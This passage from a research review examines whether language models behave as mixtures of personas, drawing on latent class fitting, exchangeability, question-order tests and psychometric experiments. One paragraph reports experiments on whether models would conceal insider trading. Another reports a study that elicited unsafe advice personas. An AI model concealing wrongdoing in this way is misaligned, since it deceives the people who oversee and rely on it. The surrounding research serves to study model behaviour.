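The prediction test compared the mixture only with models that give each item a single score, so a match-up model might have predicted the unseen pairs just as well.

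### Limits and replies

Besides correlated noise, Chawla and colleagues state two limits. Their formula doesn't adjust for features such as option order, and nothing outside the choices confirms that the components are real. They propose looking for confirmation in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

Written reasoning can show why a model answered wrongly, which the final answer alone would not. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, asked versions of ChatGPT which of two bingo cages a sample of balls had come from. GPT-3.5 often left out the prior odds, while GPT-4 usually used the right rule but made mistakes in the algebra.

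Chawla and colleagues could reply that they claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings. They also have a reason to expect this, since developers train models on text by millions of people who disagree, and then on feedback from many annotators. Their findings do count against one score per item with i.i.d. noise, and a mixture may be a useful summary even if no component is a persona. But their advice that developers should find and manage a model's separate "preference modes" needs more than a useful summary, because there may be no separate modes if the components are only a convenient description of one chooser.

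Researchers can also err by assuming a single persona. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses models' choices about payoffs and environmental causes. Within each condition, it assumes one set of preferences, one level of precision and one lapse rate. It also treats answers as independent given these values, even when the model gave several in one block. It therefore does not test whether preferences varied from block to block, which answers from the same block could have shown.

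### Fitting latent classes in practice

A latent class model can use such blocks, because it describes whole patterns of answers. Researchers usually fit it by expectation–maximisation. Suppose the algorithm's first guess is that half of all conversations express a strict persona, which reports a colleague with probability 0.9 on each of three questions, and half a lenient one, with probability 0.5. For a conversation with the answers AAA, the chance that it expresses the strict persona is

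0.5 × 0.9³ / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) = 0.85

For AAB the chance is 0.39, and for BBB it is under 0.01. The algorithm calculates these chances for every conversation and averages them to get a new weight for each persona. It then re-estimates each persona's probability of A, counting each conversation in proportion to its chance of belonging to that persona. It uses the new weights and probabilities as its next guess.

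The algorithm can miss the best fit, so researchers start it from many random guesses. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used 500 random starts on survey answers from 5,255 US adults and ran the 50 most promising to the end.

The number of classes must come from comparing fits. A common guide is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

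BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + p × ln n

Here p is the number of estimated parameters and n is the number of respondents, so each extra parameter adds ln n to the penalty. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces ln n with 2, so it penalizes extra classes less.

Song and Hong compared both criteria on their million AI-written profiles, using mentions of viewing, sharing, gaming, reading and listening.

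| Classes | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1,476,402 | 2,952,813 | 2,952,873 |
| 2 | 11 | −1,468,660 | 2,937,342 | 2,937,471 |
| 3 | 17 | −1,464,392 | 2,928,818 | 2,929,019 |
| 4 | 23 | −1,463,994 | 2,928,034 | 2,928,306 |
| 5 | 29 | −1,463,979 | 2,928,015 | 2,928,358 |

A fifth class improves the log-likelihood by about 15, which lowers the log-likelihood term of BIC by 31. But its six extra parameters add 6 × ln 1,000,000 ≈ 83 to the penalty, so BIC rises by 52. AIC adds only 12 for them and favours five classes. Significance tests did not help choose the number of classes, because with a million profiles every added class was significant.

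Song and Hong chose four classes. With 1,000 random starts, they reached the best four-class solution nine times but the best five-class solution only once, a sign that the five-class solution may be unstable. The fifth class also added no new combination of activities.

BIC doesn't always clearly indicate how many classes to use. In the survey by Rafe and colleagues, it was still falling at seven classes. They chose four, partly because further classes brought smaller improvements and a fifth contained only 1.5% of respondents. Three of their four classes are mainly somewhat, very or extremely concerned about AI, so they look more like levels on a scale of concern than three kinds of person. Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 313 latent class analyses in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* and call the choice of the number of classes "a critical but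 subjective decision". They advise narrowing the options to at most three candidate models, then checking how interpretable each is and how confidently it assigns cases to classes.

In Song and Hong's study, 73.3% of profiles fall into a class with few mentions of digital content. The other classes centre on viewing (20.8%), reading (3.8%) and listening (2.1%). The assignments are fairly uncertain. A profile placed in the listening class has, on average, only a 68% chance of belonging there. The classes also depend on what Song and Hong counted. When they counted only the names of specific services, mentions of listening almost vanished, and three classes gave the best BIC.

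These classes describe generated profiles and may not correspond to personas behind an unprompted model's choices. The system that wrote the profiles received details such as age, sex and region, so differences between classes partly reflect those details. For example, 49.4% of the profiles of people under 30 mention some activity other than viewing, compared with 2.3% for people aged 70 and over. The profiles also describe people rather than record their choices, and a single persona could have written all one million of them. Song and Hong call the classes "narrative types" and say they don't guarantee that separate groups exist. To look for personas in an unprompted model, a researcher would need to use the same prompt in every conversation and fit the classes to each conversation's answers to several questions.

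## Whether a model commits to a persona before it answers

People often confuse two claims about persona mixtures. The first is that the answers from many conversations are distributed as if different personas had given them. The second is that the model commits to one persona before it answers and keeps to it for the rest of the conversation. The answers can form a mixture without the model making such a commitment. If the prompts are identical and an ordinary language model writes nothing before its answer, it cannot have committed to different personas in different conversations.

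### Where the randomness enters

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute activations for every token in the text. The software caches many of these activations to avoid computing them again. The cache's contents depend only on the text and the model's fixed parameters, so it can't hold a choice of persona that these don't already determine. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that chance enters only when the software selects the next token, after the text has fixed the model's state. That random selection affects later computation only through the token selected.

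Suppose 100 conversations begin with the same question about padded expense claims. Just before the first answer, the model is in the same state in all 100, so it can't already be strict in 70 of them and lenient in 30. The state may contain information about both kinds of character, which tests on activations could check, but that information is the same every time. If the model does commit to a persona before it answers, it must commit to the same one in every conversation.

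This argument assumes identical prompts. In everyday use, prompts may include the date, the user's name or notes from earlier chats, and any of these could bring out a different persona before the model writes its first word. Hardware rounding can also make activations differ slightly between runs on the same prompt, though these differences are unlikely to select a persona.

The argument can also apply to recurrent models, which pass an internal state from one step to the next. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) recommends them because transformers are poor at tracking a changing situation. Two copies of a recurrent model that read the same text by the same fixed rules end up in the same state. They could hold different personas only if a random draw entered the state without appearing in the text.

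### A mixture without a prior choice

A model can still produce exactly the answers of a persona mixture. Case 3 mixes two equally common personas, which report a colleague with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Now take a model that never selects a persona and follows these rules instead:

- Answer A to the first question with probability 0.70.
- If the first answer was A, answer A to the second question with probability 0.757.
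- If the first answer was B, answer A to the second question with probability 0.567.

The share of AA is then 0.70 × 0.757 = 0.53, and the other three shares also match the joint table for case 3.

The same construction works for any mixture and any number of questions, because every joint distribution can be written as a chain of single answers:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

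Therefore, for every chooser that picks a persona first, another chooser picks one answer at a time and produces each conversation with the same probability, so no one can tell the two apart by analyzing the finished conversations.

The probabilities in the rules can be read as averages over the two personas, weighted by the chance that each is answering. After one A, the chance that the strict persona is answering rises from 50% to 64%, so the probability of another A is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.757 with unrounded weights. After one B, the chance that it is the strict persona falls to 17%. After nine As and one B, it is 97.5%, so the model will answer almost exactly as the strict persona would from then on. This is close to a commitment, but it formed gradually and depends on the text. The superposition of characters that Shanahan and colleagues describe would narrow in this way. A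 reply in full sentences could narrow it much faster than a single letter, because tone and reasons reveal more about a character.

### Exchangeable answers and Bayesian prediction

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that links the two descriptions. A sequence of answers is exchangeable if changing the order never changes the probability, so that AAB, ABA and BAA are equally likely. De Finetti showed that any infinite exchangeable sequence of As and Bs has the same distribution as a mixture in which chance first picks a number θ and each answer is then A with probability θ, independently of the others. A particular sequence with a As and b Bs has the probability

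P(sequence) = average of θ^a × (1 − θ)^b over the distribution of θ

In case 3, θ is 0.9 or 0.5. The theorem guarantees that a description with θ exists, but not that anything picked θ at the start. For example, draws from the urn whose contents change after each draw are exchangeable, even though its share of red balls keeps changing.

De Finetti's theorem can fail for short sequences. Suppose a model answers A or B with equal probability and then always gives the opposite answer when asked again. AB and BA are equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable, but no mixture of personas that each answer independently with fixed probabilities produces only pairs that disagree. Vo and colleagues found that models varied their answers to questions that called for a random choice because they could see their earlier answers. Such models could behave a little like this.

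Researchers have tested a related property in studies of in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Many had suggested that models do this in a Bayesian way, by averaging over the possible values of a hidden quantity and updating their weights after each example. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a necessary condition called the martingale property:

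P(next item | data so far) = P(any later item | data so far)

The right-hand side averages over everything that might come in between. Case 3 satisfies the equation. After one A, the second answer is A with probability 0.757. The third is A with probability 0.806 after AA and 0.606 after AB. Weighted by the probability of each second answer, these average to 0.757 × 0.806 + 0.243 × 0.606 = 0.757.

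Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models the results of 50 simulated coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The models left that range more often over 100 flips. On data from a normal distribution, all but GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They point out that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and 63% in 100.

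Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction but argue that the deviations make predictions only slightly worse. They measured how many more bits a model's predictions needed than ideal ones, on a scale where a fair coin flip carries one bit. After 256 coin flips, and with slight smoothing, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 for one with 14 billion.

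These experiments used numbers and simple made-up patient records rather than moral choices, so they are only indirect evidence about personas. They do show that a model can come close to averaging over a hidden quantity without selecting a value for it. They also suggest that a fixed mixture may describe a short series of answers better than a long one. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies the finding to simulated survey respondents and warns that dependence on order undermines such data when order is known not to matter.

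### Changing the order of the questions

When the questions differ, this reasoning leads to a test. Suppose persona k is in place before the conversation starts and reports padded expenses with probability aₖ and tax fraud with probability bₖ, whatever the model has already said. The share of conversations that report both is

P(report both) = Σₖ πₖ aₖ bₖ

This formula and those for the other three combinations do not depend on the order of the questions. If a researcher asks about expenses first in half of the conversations and tax first in the other half, each combination should have the same share in both halves.

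Nothing in how models work guarantees that a model commits to a persona before it answers. *SCBO* (2026), which studies how to put several survey questions into one prompt, notes that later answers can depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training doesn't require a model to represent two statements the same way when their order changes.

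A single hypothetical persona reports padded expenses 70% of the time and tax fraud 50% of the time when that question comes first. On the second question, it repeats its first answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise answers independently.

| First question | Report both | Expenses only | Tax only | Report neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | 45.5% | 24.5% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Tax | 39.5% | 24.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% |

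The answers are correlated in both orders, as they would be in a mixture. But the rows differ, so no single fixed mixture explains both orders. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take roughly 900 conversations in each order.

A weaker test from research on human surveys would miss this, because it requires only that the two answers disagree equally often in both orders. In the table, they disagree 35% of the time in either order. Kang (2026) examines this test in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* and proves that a chooser who sometimes repeats the first answer in this way always passes it.

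In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of Americans said Bill Clinton was honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's rating was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. A respondent's two answers differed 22.1% of the time in one order and 22.5% in the other. The respondents were different people who had their own opinions before the poll, yet their answers failed the stricter test. Failing it therefore does not rule out stable characters, because a stable character can answer differently after thinking about something else.

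Passing the test does not show that a model commits to a persona either. The model that follows the step-by-step rules for case 3 produces the same table whichever question comes first, but it never selects a persona. The test is still useful for checking whether one mixture describes both orders, as latent class models assume.

The first question is in the prompt before the language model produces anything, so it can change which personas are likely. A researcher could reduce this effect by showing both questions at the start and changing only which one the model must answer first.

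The test also needs questions that the model doesn't answer the same way nearly every time. Kang tried the weaker version on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using the probabilities it gave the two possible answers. These were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. When the model answered as a survey respondent, the same was true of 7 of 8 pairs. Changing the labels on the answers also altered several results. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether the model's answers come from a mixture of personas.

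### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the lack of commitment with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. In their account, the chatbot produces each answer on the spot without having selected an object, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits them, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start.

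Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into experiments on 17 models. In the first, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the transcript has the model confirm that it has done so. The user then asks whether the number is 1, or 2, and so on, with only one such question per conversation and 200 conversations for each number. If every conversation contains one hidden number and the model answers truthfully, then

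P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

This is true no matter how much the model favours some numbers, because each conversation would produce a "yes" to exactly one of the ten questions. Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, had totals below 0.05 because they almost always answered "no".

A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model picked a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 for ten numbers, answering yes to 7 in about 60% of conversations and to 6 in 20%. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the result for ten numbers looks like a coincidence. At a temperature of 0.1, the model answered yes to 7 in about 90% of conversations and rarely to anything else. That is compatible with the model leaning towards 7 in every conversation rather than picking a number afresh in each one.

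In the second experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and compare it with others on properties such as size and weight, for up to 250 questions. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o avoided contradictions in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object, but their control condition suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games.

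In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's supposed choice stayed the same during a game. They told four models to secretly select one item from a list of ten numbers or other items, and after each turn they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, which one it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with other items, and at least once in every game. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, so most of these changes must have come from the growing text rather than from chance. Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as drift in the model's internal belief.

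Shkolnikov objects that there was no earlier choice to drift from. He told two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". The wording of a longer reply might have contained a clue to the choice, but this reply was the same in every run, so the model's state was too. When he then asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that number about 99.9% of their probability, and the drift almost disappeared. The models could keep a secret choice once it was in the text, but before that they only tended to name some options more often than others.

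### How written reasoning can record a choice

Many recent models write out reasoning before they reply. That reasoning is sampled, so a model can make different choices in different conversations with the same prompt, then keep to its choice in the reply. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue.

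Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that such a record is necessary. Suppose the visible conversation fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player asks whether the word contains an N. The correct answer is yes for "planet" and no for "puzzle". A model with access only to the visible conversation has the same chance of saying yes in both cases, so it can't guarantee a correct answer for whichever word is meant to be the secret.

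They tested this with Hangman and a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, copying each game after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In others, they asked whether each of five candidates that fitted the game so far was the secret. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed, rejected the other candidates, and had not leaked the secret earlier. They ran each condition 50 times.

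| | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning deleted | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Keeping the reasoning made a large difference in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen3 32B with the hidden illness, possibly because the model tended to name the illness openly, which counted as a failure.

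Reasoning can record a model's choice only if it comes before the question and remains available afterwards. In Huang and colleagues' number game, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also failed to reach a total of 1. The transcript contained only a standard sentence saying that the model had thought of a number, so any reasoning about the guess came too late to record a choice made earlier.

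Chat software often deletes reasoning between turns. When Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025, its reasoning summary showed that it chose GALAXY on the first turn. On the next turn, it reasoned from the word JUNGLE and said there was no A. Mozer and colleagues report a similar failure in a number game, where Gemini 3 Thinking wrote down 42, then replied "lower" to a guess of 42. They believe the 42 was still in the model's input. If so, the model failed to use a recorded choice. If the software had deleted the 42, the model would have had no record to use.

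When a model reasons in writing before a choice such as whether to report a colleague, much of a 70/30 split in its answers can arise during the reasoning. A researcher can check this by keeping one piece of reasoning fixed, sampling the answer after it many times, and repeating this for other pieces. If the answer is nearly always A after some pieces and B after others, it was settled during the reasoning, though the reasoning may simply have stated the answer. In Shkolnikov's experiments on whether models would conceal insider trading, about 87% of the reasoning texts stated the eventual answer before the point where he measured the answer probabilities. He therefore repeated the measurement after cutting each text off before the first sentence that committed to an answer.

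Even then, the reasoning might have settled only that one question. To look for a persona, the researcher can resample the answer to a second question instead. With a reasoning model that behaves as in case 3, the researcher can select the conversations in which it reported the padded expenses, keep each one fixed, including its reasoning, and sample the answer about tax fraud 50 times. If the reasoning recorded which persona was answering, the share of "report" answers should be close to 90% in about 64% of these conversations and close to 50% in the rest. If the software deletes the reasoning and leaves only the letter A from the first response, the share should be about 76% in all of them. The joint table of first and second answers could be the same either way.

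## Experiments on correlated answers within one conversation

A researcher can test for a mixture of personas by starting many conversations with the same prompt, asking the same several questions in each, and calculating how the answers correlate across conversations. Correlated answers would suggest a mixture, while uncorrelated answers would suggest randomness within one persona.

All the conversations must come from the same model. Suppose two models each have a single persona, and one reports colleagues 90% of the time and the other 50%. Pooling equal numbers of their conversations would give exactly the table for case 3, with a correlation of 0.19 between two questions. Some studies of questionnaire answers describe such differences between models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires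 to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores. They sent each item in a separate request, so this dimension describes differences between models rather than between one model's conversations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) put 15 runs from each of 25 models into one factor analysis, so its factors could reflect differences between models, between runs of the same model, or both.

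### A value questionnaire answered 300 times

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on one model at a time. Their questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to take care of those close to them. The respondent rates each person from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and three items measure each of 19 values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged these values in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours and less about the values on the opposite side. For example, people who want independence usually also want novelty but care less about conformity.

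Rozen and colleagues tested six models that are now several generations old. Each model received all 57 items at once and replied with a list of ratings. The researchers repeated this 300 times for each prompt, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. From each set of 300 lists, they calculated the correlation between every pair of values and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They measured the squared distance between this map and one based on 53,472 people.

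| | Plain prompt, temperature 0 | Plain prompt, 0.7 | Value prompt, 0 | Value prompt, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The plain prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The value prompt added an instruction to answer as a person with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, and the value changed from run to run. At temperature 0, GPT-4's distance from the human pattern was 0.92 with the plain prompt and 0.23 with the value prompt.

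That improvement says little about an unprompted mixture, because the researchers themselves supplied the differences between conversations. They found that ratings peaked at the value named in the prompt and were lowest on the opposite side of the circle, roughly following a sine wave. Let θᵢ be the position of value i on the circle, and suppose that naming value a gives value i a rating proportional to cos(θᵢ − θₐ), measured from the average. If the named values are spread evenly around the circle, then

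Correlation(i, j) = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

This is the circular pattern found in people. A model with no personas of its own would produce it just by following the instructions.

The plain prompt is the relevant test because, with it, differences between conversations have to come almost entirely from chance. Rozen and colleagues concluded that with this prompt the models tended either to vary very little or to rate items about the same value inconsistently. If the ratings hardly vary, there is no mixture to find. If they are inconsistent for the same value, randomness within one persona would produce that pattern. Both findings count against a mixture of personas with different values, at least in these models.

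The distances are harder to interpret. If the researchers scaled the maps in the usual way, a map with 19 values placed at random would be about 0.92 from the human map on average, so GPT-4's unprompted answers showed no sign of the human pattern. But a mixture of personas could also be far from that pattern. If two error-free personas favoured opposite halves of the circle, every correlation would be +1 or −1 and the values would sit at two points on the map. That map would be about 0.6 from the human one.

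Llama 3.1 70B had a distance of 0.44 at temperature 0.7, much less than that of a random map. Its unprompted conversations therefore seem to have differed from each other partly in the way people do. This could come from a mixture of personas, or from earlier ratings influencing later ratings of similar items.

The results at temperature 0 are the least informative, although they include the 0.92. Repeated runs should be almost identical at that setting. Half of the runs used a version of the questionnaire describing men and the other half used one describing women, so much of the remaining variation probably came from this difference in the prompt.

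In a larger follow-up, *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave value prompts to seven models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B, and ran each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They combined the answers into simulated populations and compared the correlations with human ones, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Populations built only from value prompts, weighted by the share of people who hold each value as their dominant one, averaged 80.9. When unprompted runs made up 53% of the population, to represent people without a dominant value, the average rose to 82.8.

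Yehudai and colleagues infer from this result that unprompted models are a good stand-in for such people, but the result would be possible even if unprompted conversations never varied. If every unprompted conversation gave the same ratings, equal to the average ratings in the other conversations, adding them would shrink every variance and covariance by the same factor and leave the correlations unchanged. Analysing the unprompted conversations separately would be a better test.

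### Personality questionnaires

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, did analyse unprompted runs separately. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo 102 personality items in a single prompt, about 400 times per model. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why many answers correlate. In people, for example, answers about enjoying parties and talking to strangers correlate because both reflect extraversion.

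The researchers had to exclude GPT-4 Turbo because it gave some items the same rating in every run. For the other two models, the 42 items about dark traits such as cruelty did not share enough variance for a factor analysis. The other 60 items were meant to measure six traits, but fitting those traits gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. An analysis that did not assume the six traits found mostly arbitrary factors. The first consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, where agreement means less of the trait, such as "I am quiet" on a scale of extraversion.

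GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for honesty and humility also correlated at about +0.4 with its scores for every dark trait. In the human sample, these correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. A mixture of honest and ruthless personas would have produced negative correlations.

The main experiment has a flaw for this purpose, because the researchers drew a different temperature between 0 and 1 for each run, and temperature can create correlations by itself. Suppose a single persona reports a colleague 70% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperatures near 0. If half of the conversations use each setting, the answers to two unrelated questions of this kind will have a correlation of 0.18, almost the same as in case 3.

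Peereboom and colleagues partly dealt with this by collecting another 401 responses per model at each of ten fixed temperatures. They again found no sensible factors. They point out that factor analysis can't work if a model resembles one individual rather than a population, because one individual doesn't vary enough in the underlying traits. Randomness within one persona should therefore lead to roughly this failure to find traits, though a mixture of personas that don't differ along human personality traits could also have produced it.

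Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, also found that without persona prompts, the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. They therefore set the answer to the first of 60 questions themselves, using each of the five possible ratings, and let the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. This produced enough variation to analyse, but did not reproduce the five traits found in people. With this method, the differences between conversations began with an answer that the model hadn't chosen.

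### Evidence from newer models

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, studied seven models that were current in December 2025. In one condition, the models received no persona. In each of its 50 conversations, a model wrote about a typical workday and rated itself on 12 symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for a total score between 0 and 36.

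The researchers don't report correlations between the 12 ratings, but the spread of the totals gives some information about them. Each rating runs from 0 to 3, so its standard deviation can't exceed 1.5. If the ratings were uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their sum could be at most √12 × 1.5 ≈ 5.2. DeepSeek V3.2's totals had a standard deviation of 6.28, so its ratings must have been positively correlated within conversations. That figure has some sampling error because it comes from only fifty conversations, but the limit of 5.2 is generous, since it assumes that every symptom is rated 0 in half of the conversations and 3 in the other half.

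This is some of the better evidence that an unprompted model's conversations differ in a consistent way, but they may not differ in personality. DeepSeek may have rated every symptom 0 in some conversations because software has no attention problems, and answered like a typical person in others. That might count as two personas or as two ways of reading the question. The account of the workday could also have influenced which character the model played when giving the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's totals had a standard deviation of only 0.88, so there is little variation for a mixture to explain on this subject.

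In a second experiment, the models rated themselves three times during an 18-turn conversation. After allowing for the assigned persona, the model and the prompt, lasting differences between conversations explained 5.5% of the variance and other fluctuations 2.6%. The lasting differences seem to suggest that a model settles into a slightly different character in each conversation, but the 5.5% is probably too high. The analysis wrongly assumes that changing the model has the same effect on every persona, so it counts variation in that effect as differences between conversations. In the first experiment, for example, the persona with moderate symptoms scored 15.7 on average with Claude and 22.1 with GPT-OSS.

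### How earlier answers affect later ones

When the prompt is identical and each answer is one word, any correlation must come from later answers depending on earlier ones. The model may carry over only a word or an opinion, or it may infer a character that also affects its answers on unrelated subjects.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the influence of a single word in 22 open-weight models. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong set the model's first answer to "Yes" or "No" and calculated the change in its second answer:

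κ = log-odds of a second "Yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of a second "Yes" after "No"

When the prompt is fixed, an inserted "Yes" is the same text as a "Yes" the model chose, so it has the same effect on the next answer. κ therefore equals the logarithm of the odds ratio in the table of answer pairs. For case 3, this is ln(0.53 × 0.13 / 0.17²) ≈ 0.87. A researcher who can read a model's token probabilities can calculate κ from two inputs instead of sampling hundreds of conversations.

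Armstrong found that the first answer could shift the second towards the same word or away from it, depending on the questions, so a habit of repeating "Yes" can't fully explain the effect. The effect is still weak evidence of a persona, because both questions are about the same thing. Someone who thinks chess is a sport has a reason to consider it physically demanding, whatever their character. The main prompt also asked for the answers of a randomly selected adult, which encourages the model to play different people.

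Earlier answers can also affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) prompted models to be either safe or unsafe in one area, such as medical advice, and had them answer questions in that area. The models were then asked nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" Whether the persona was safe or unsafe affected how likely the model was to answer "Yes". Radmard then took the questions on which the two personas differed most and copied them, with the answers that one persona favoured, into a new conversation with no persona prompt or earlier advice.

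Answers from an unsafe persona usually made unsafe advice more likely in the new conversation than random answers to the same questions in the same order did. With Mistral Small 24B, this happened in every area of advice that Radmard tested. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent, and only answers collected after medical advice affected all areas. However, when Radmard removed the persona prompt but left the dangerous advice in place before collecting Mistral's nonsense answers, those answers made unsafe advice less likely. He suggests that the model may have taken on a defensive character after seeing advice it had no reason to give.

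*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes these results to inference about the persona behind the earlier answers. Copying an earlier opinion can't explain them, because the nonsense questions have nothing to do with safety. If the paper is right, a few chance answers at the start of a conversation could bring out a persona that shapes the rest. The effect is probably weaker with ordinary questions, because Radmard selected the questions and answers that best distinguished the personas.

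Yehudai and colleagues ran a similar experiment with meaningful answers. They showed models a value questionnaire that another model had filled in after being instructed to hold a particular value, then compared the models' behaviour in areas such as charitable giving with that of people who hold the same value. The match scored 41.5 out of 100 with the completed questionnaire alone and 59.0 with the instruction alone, so the questionnaire's forty ratings had a good part of the instruction's effect.

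### Conversation history and stability

Models often answer more consistently when they can see their earlier answers. Sühr and colleagues gave models persona prompts and compared asking 60 questions in one conversation with asking each in a separate conversation. For Llama 2, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well items on the same trait agree, was 0.94 in shared conversations and 0.85 in separate ones. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the difference was only 0.02. *CAPE* (2025) also found that seven models gave more consistent answers overall when they could see their earlier ones. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which did not become more consistent across temperatures.

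In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models 71 personality questions at temperature 0 and measured how much the answer to each question varied over 250 runs with different wordings. Showing the models earlier answers increased this variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones.

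Answers can vary more between runs while staying consistent within each run. If conversation history made some conversations strict throughout and others lenient throughout, the answers to each question would vary more from run to run, but each conversation would express a clearer character. Tosato and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each answer, which can't distinguish this pattern from plain instability. Correlations between the 71 answers within each run could distinguish the two, and their experiments have already produced the data.

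*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' stated intentions with what they then did. When the self-report and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for giving in to others' opinions and 0.22 for taking risks in a card game. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for giving in to others' opinions disappeared. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that the models had been acting on their earlier answers, which were still in the conversation.

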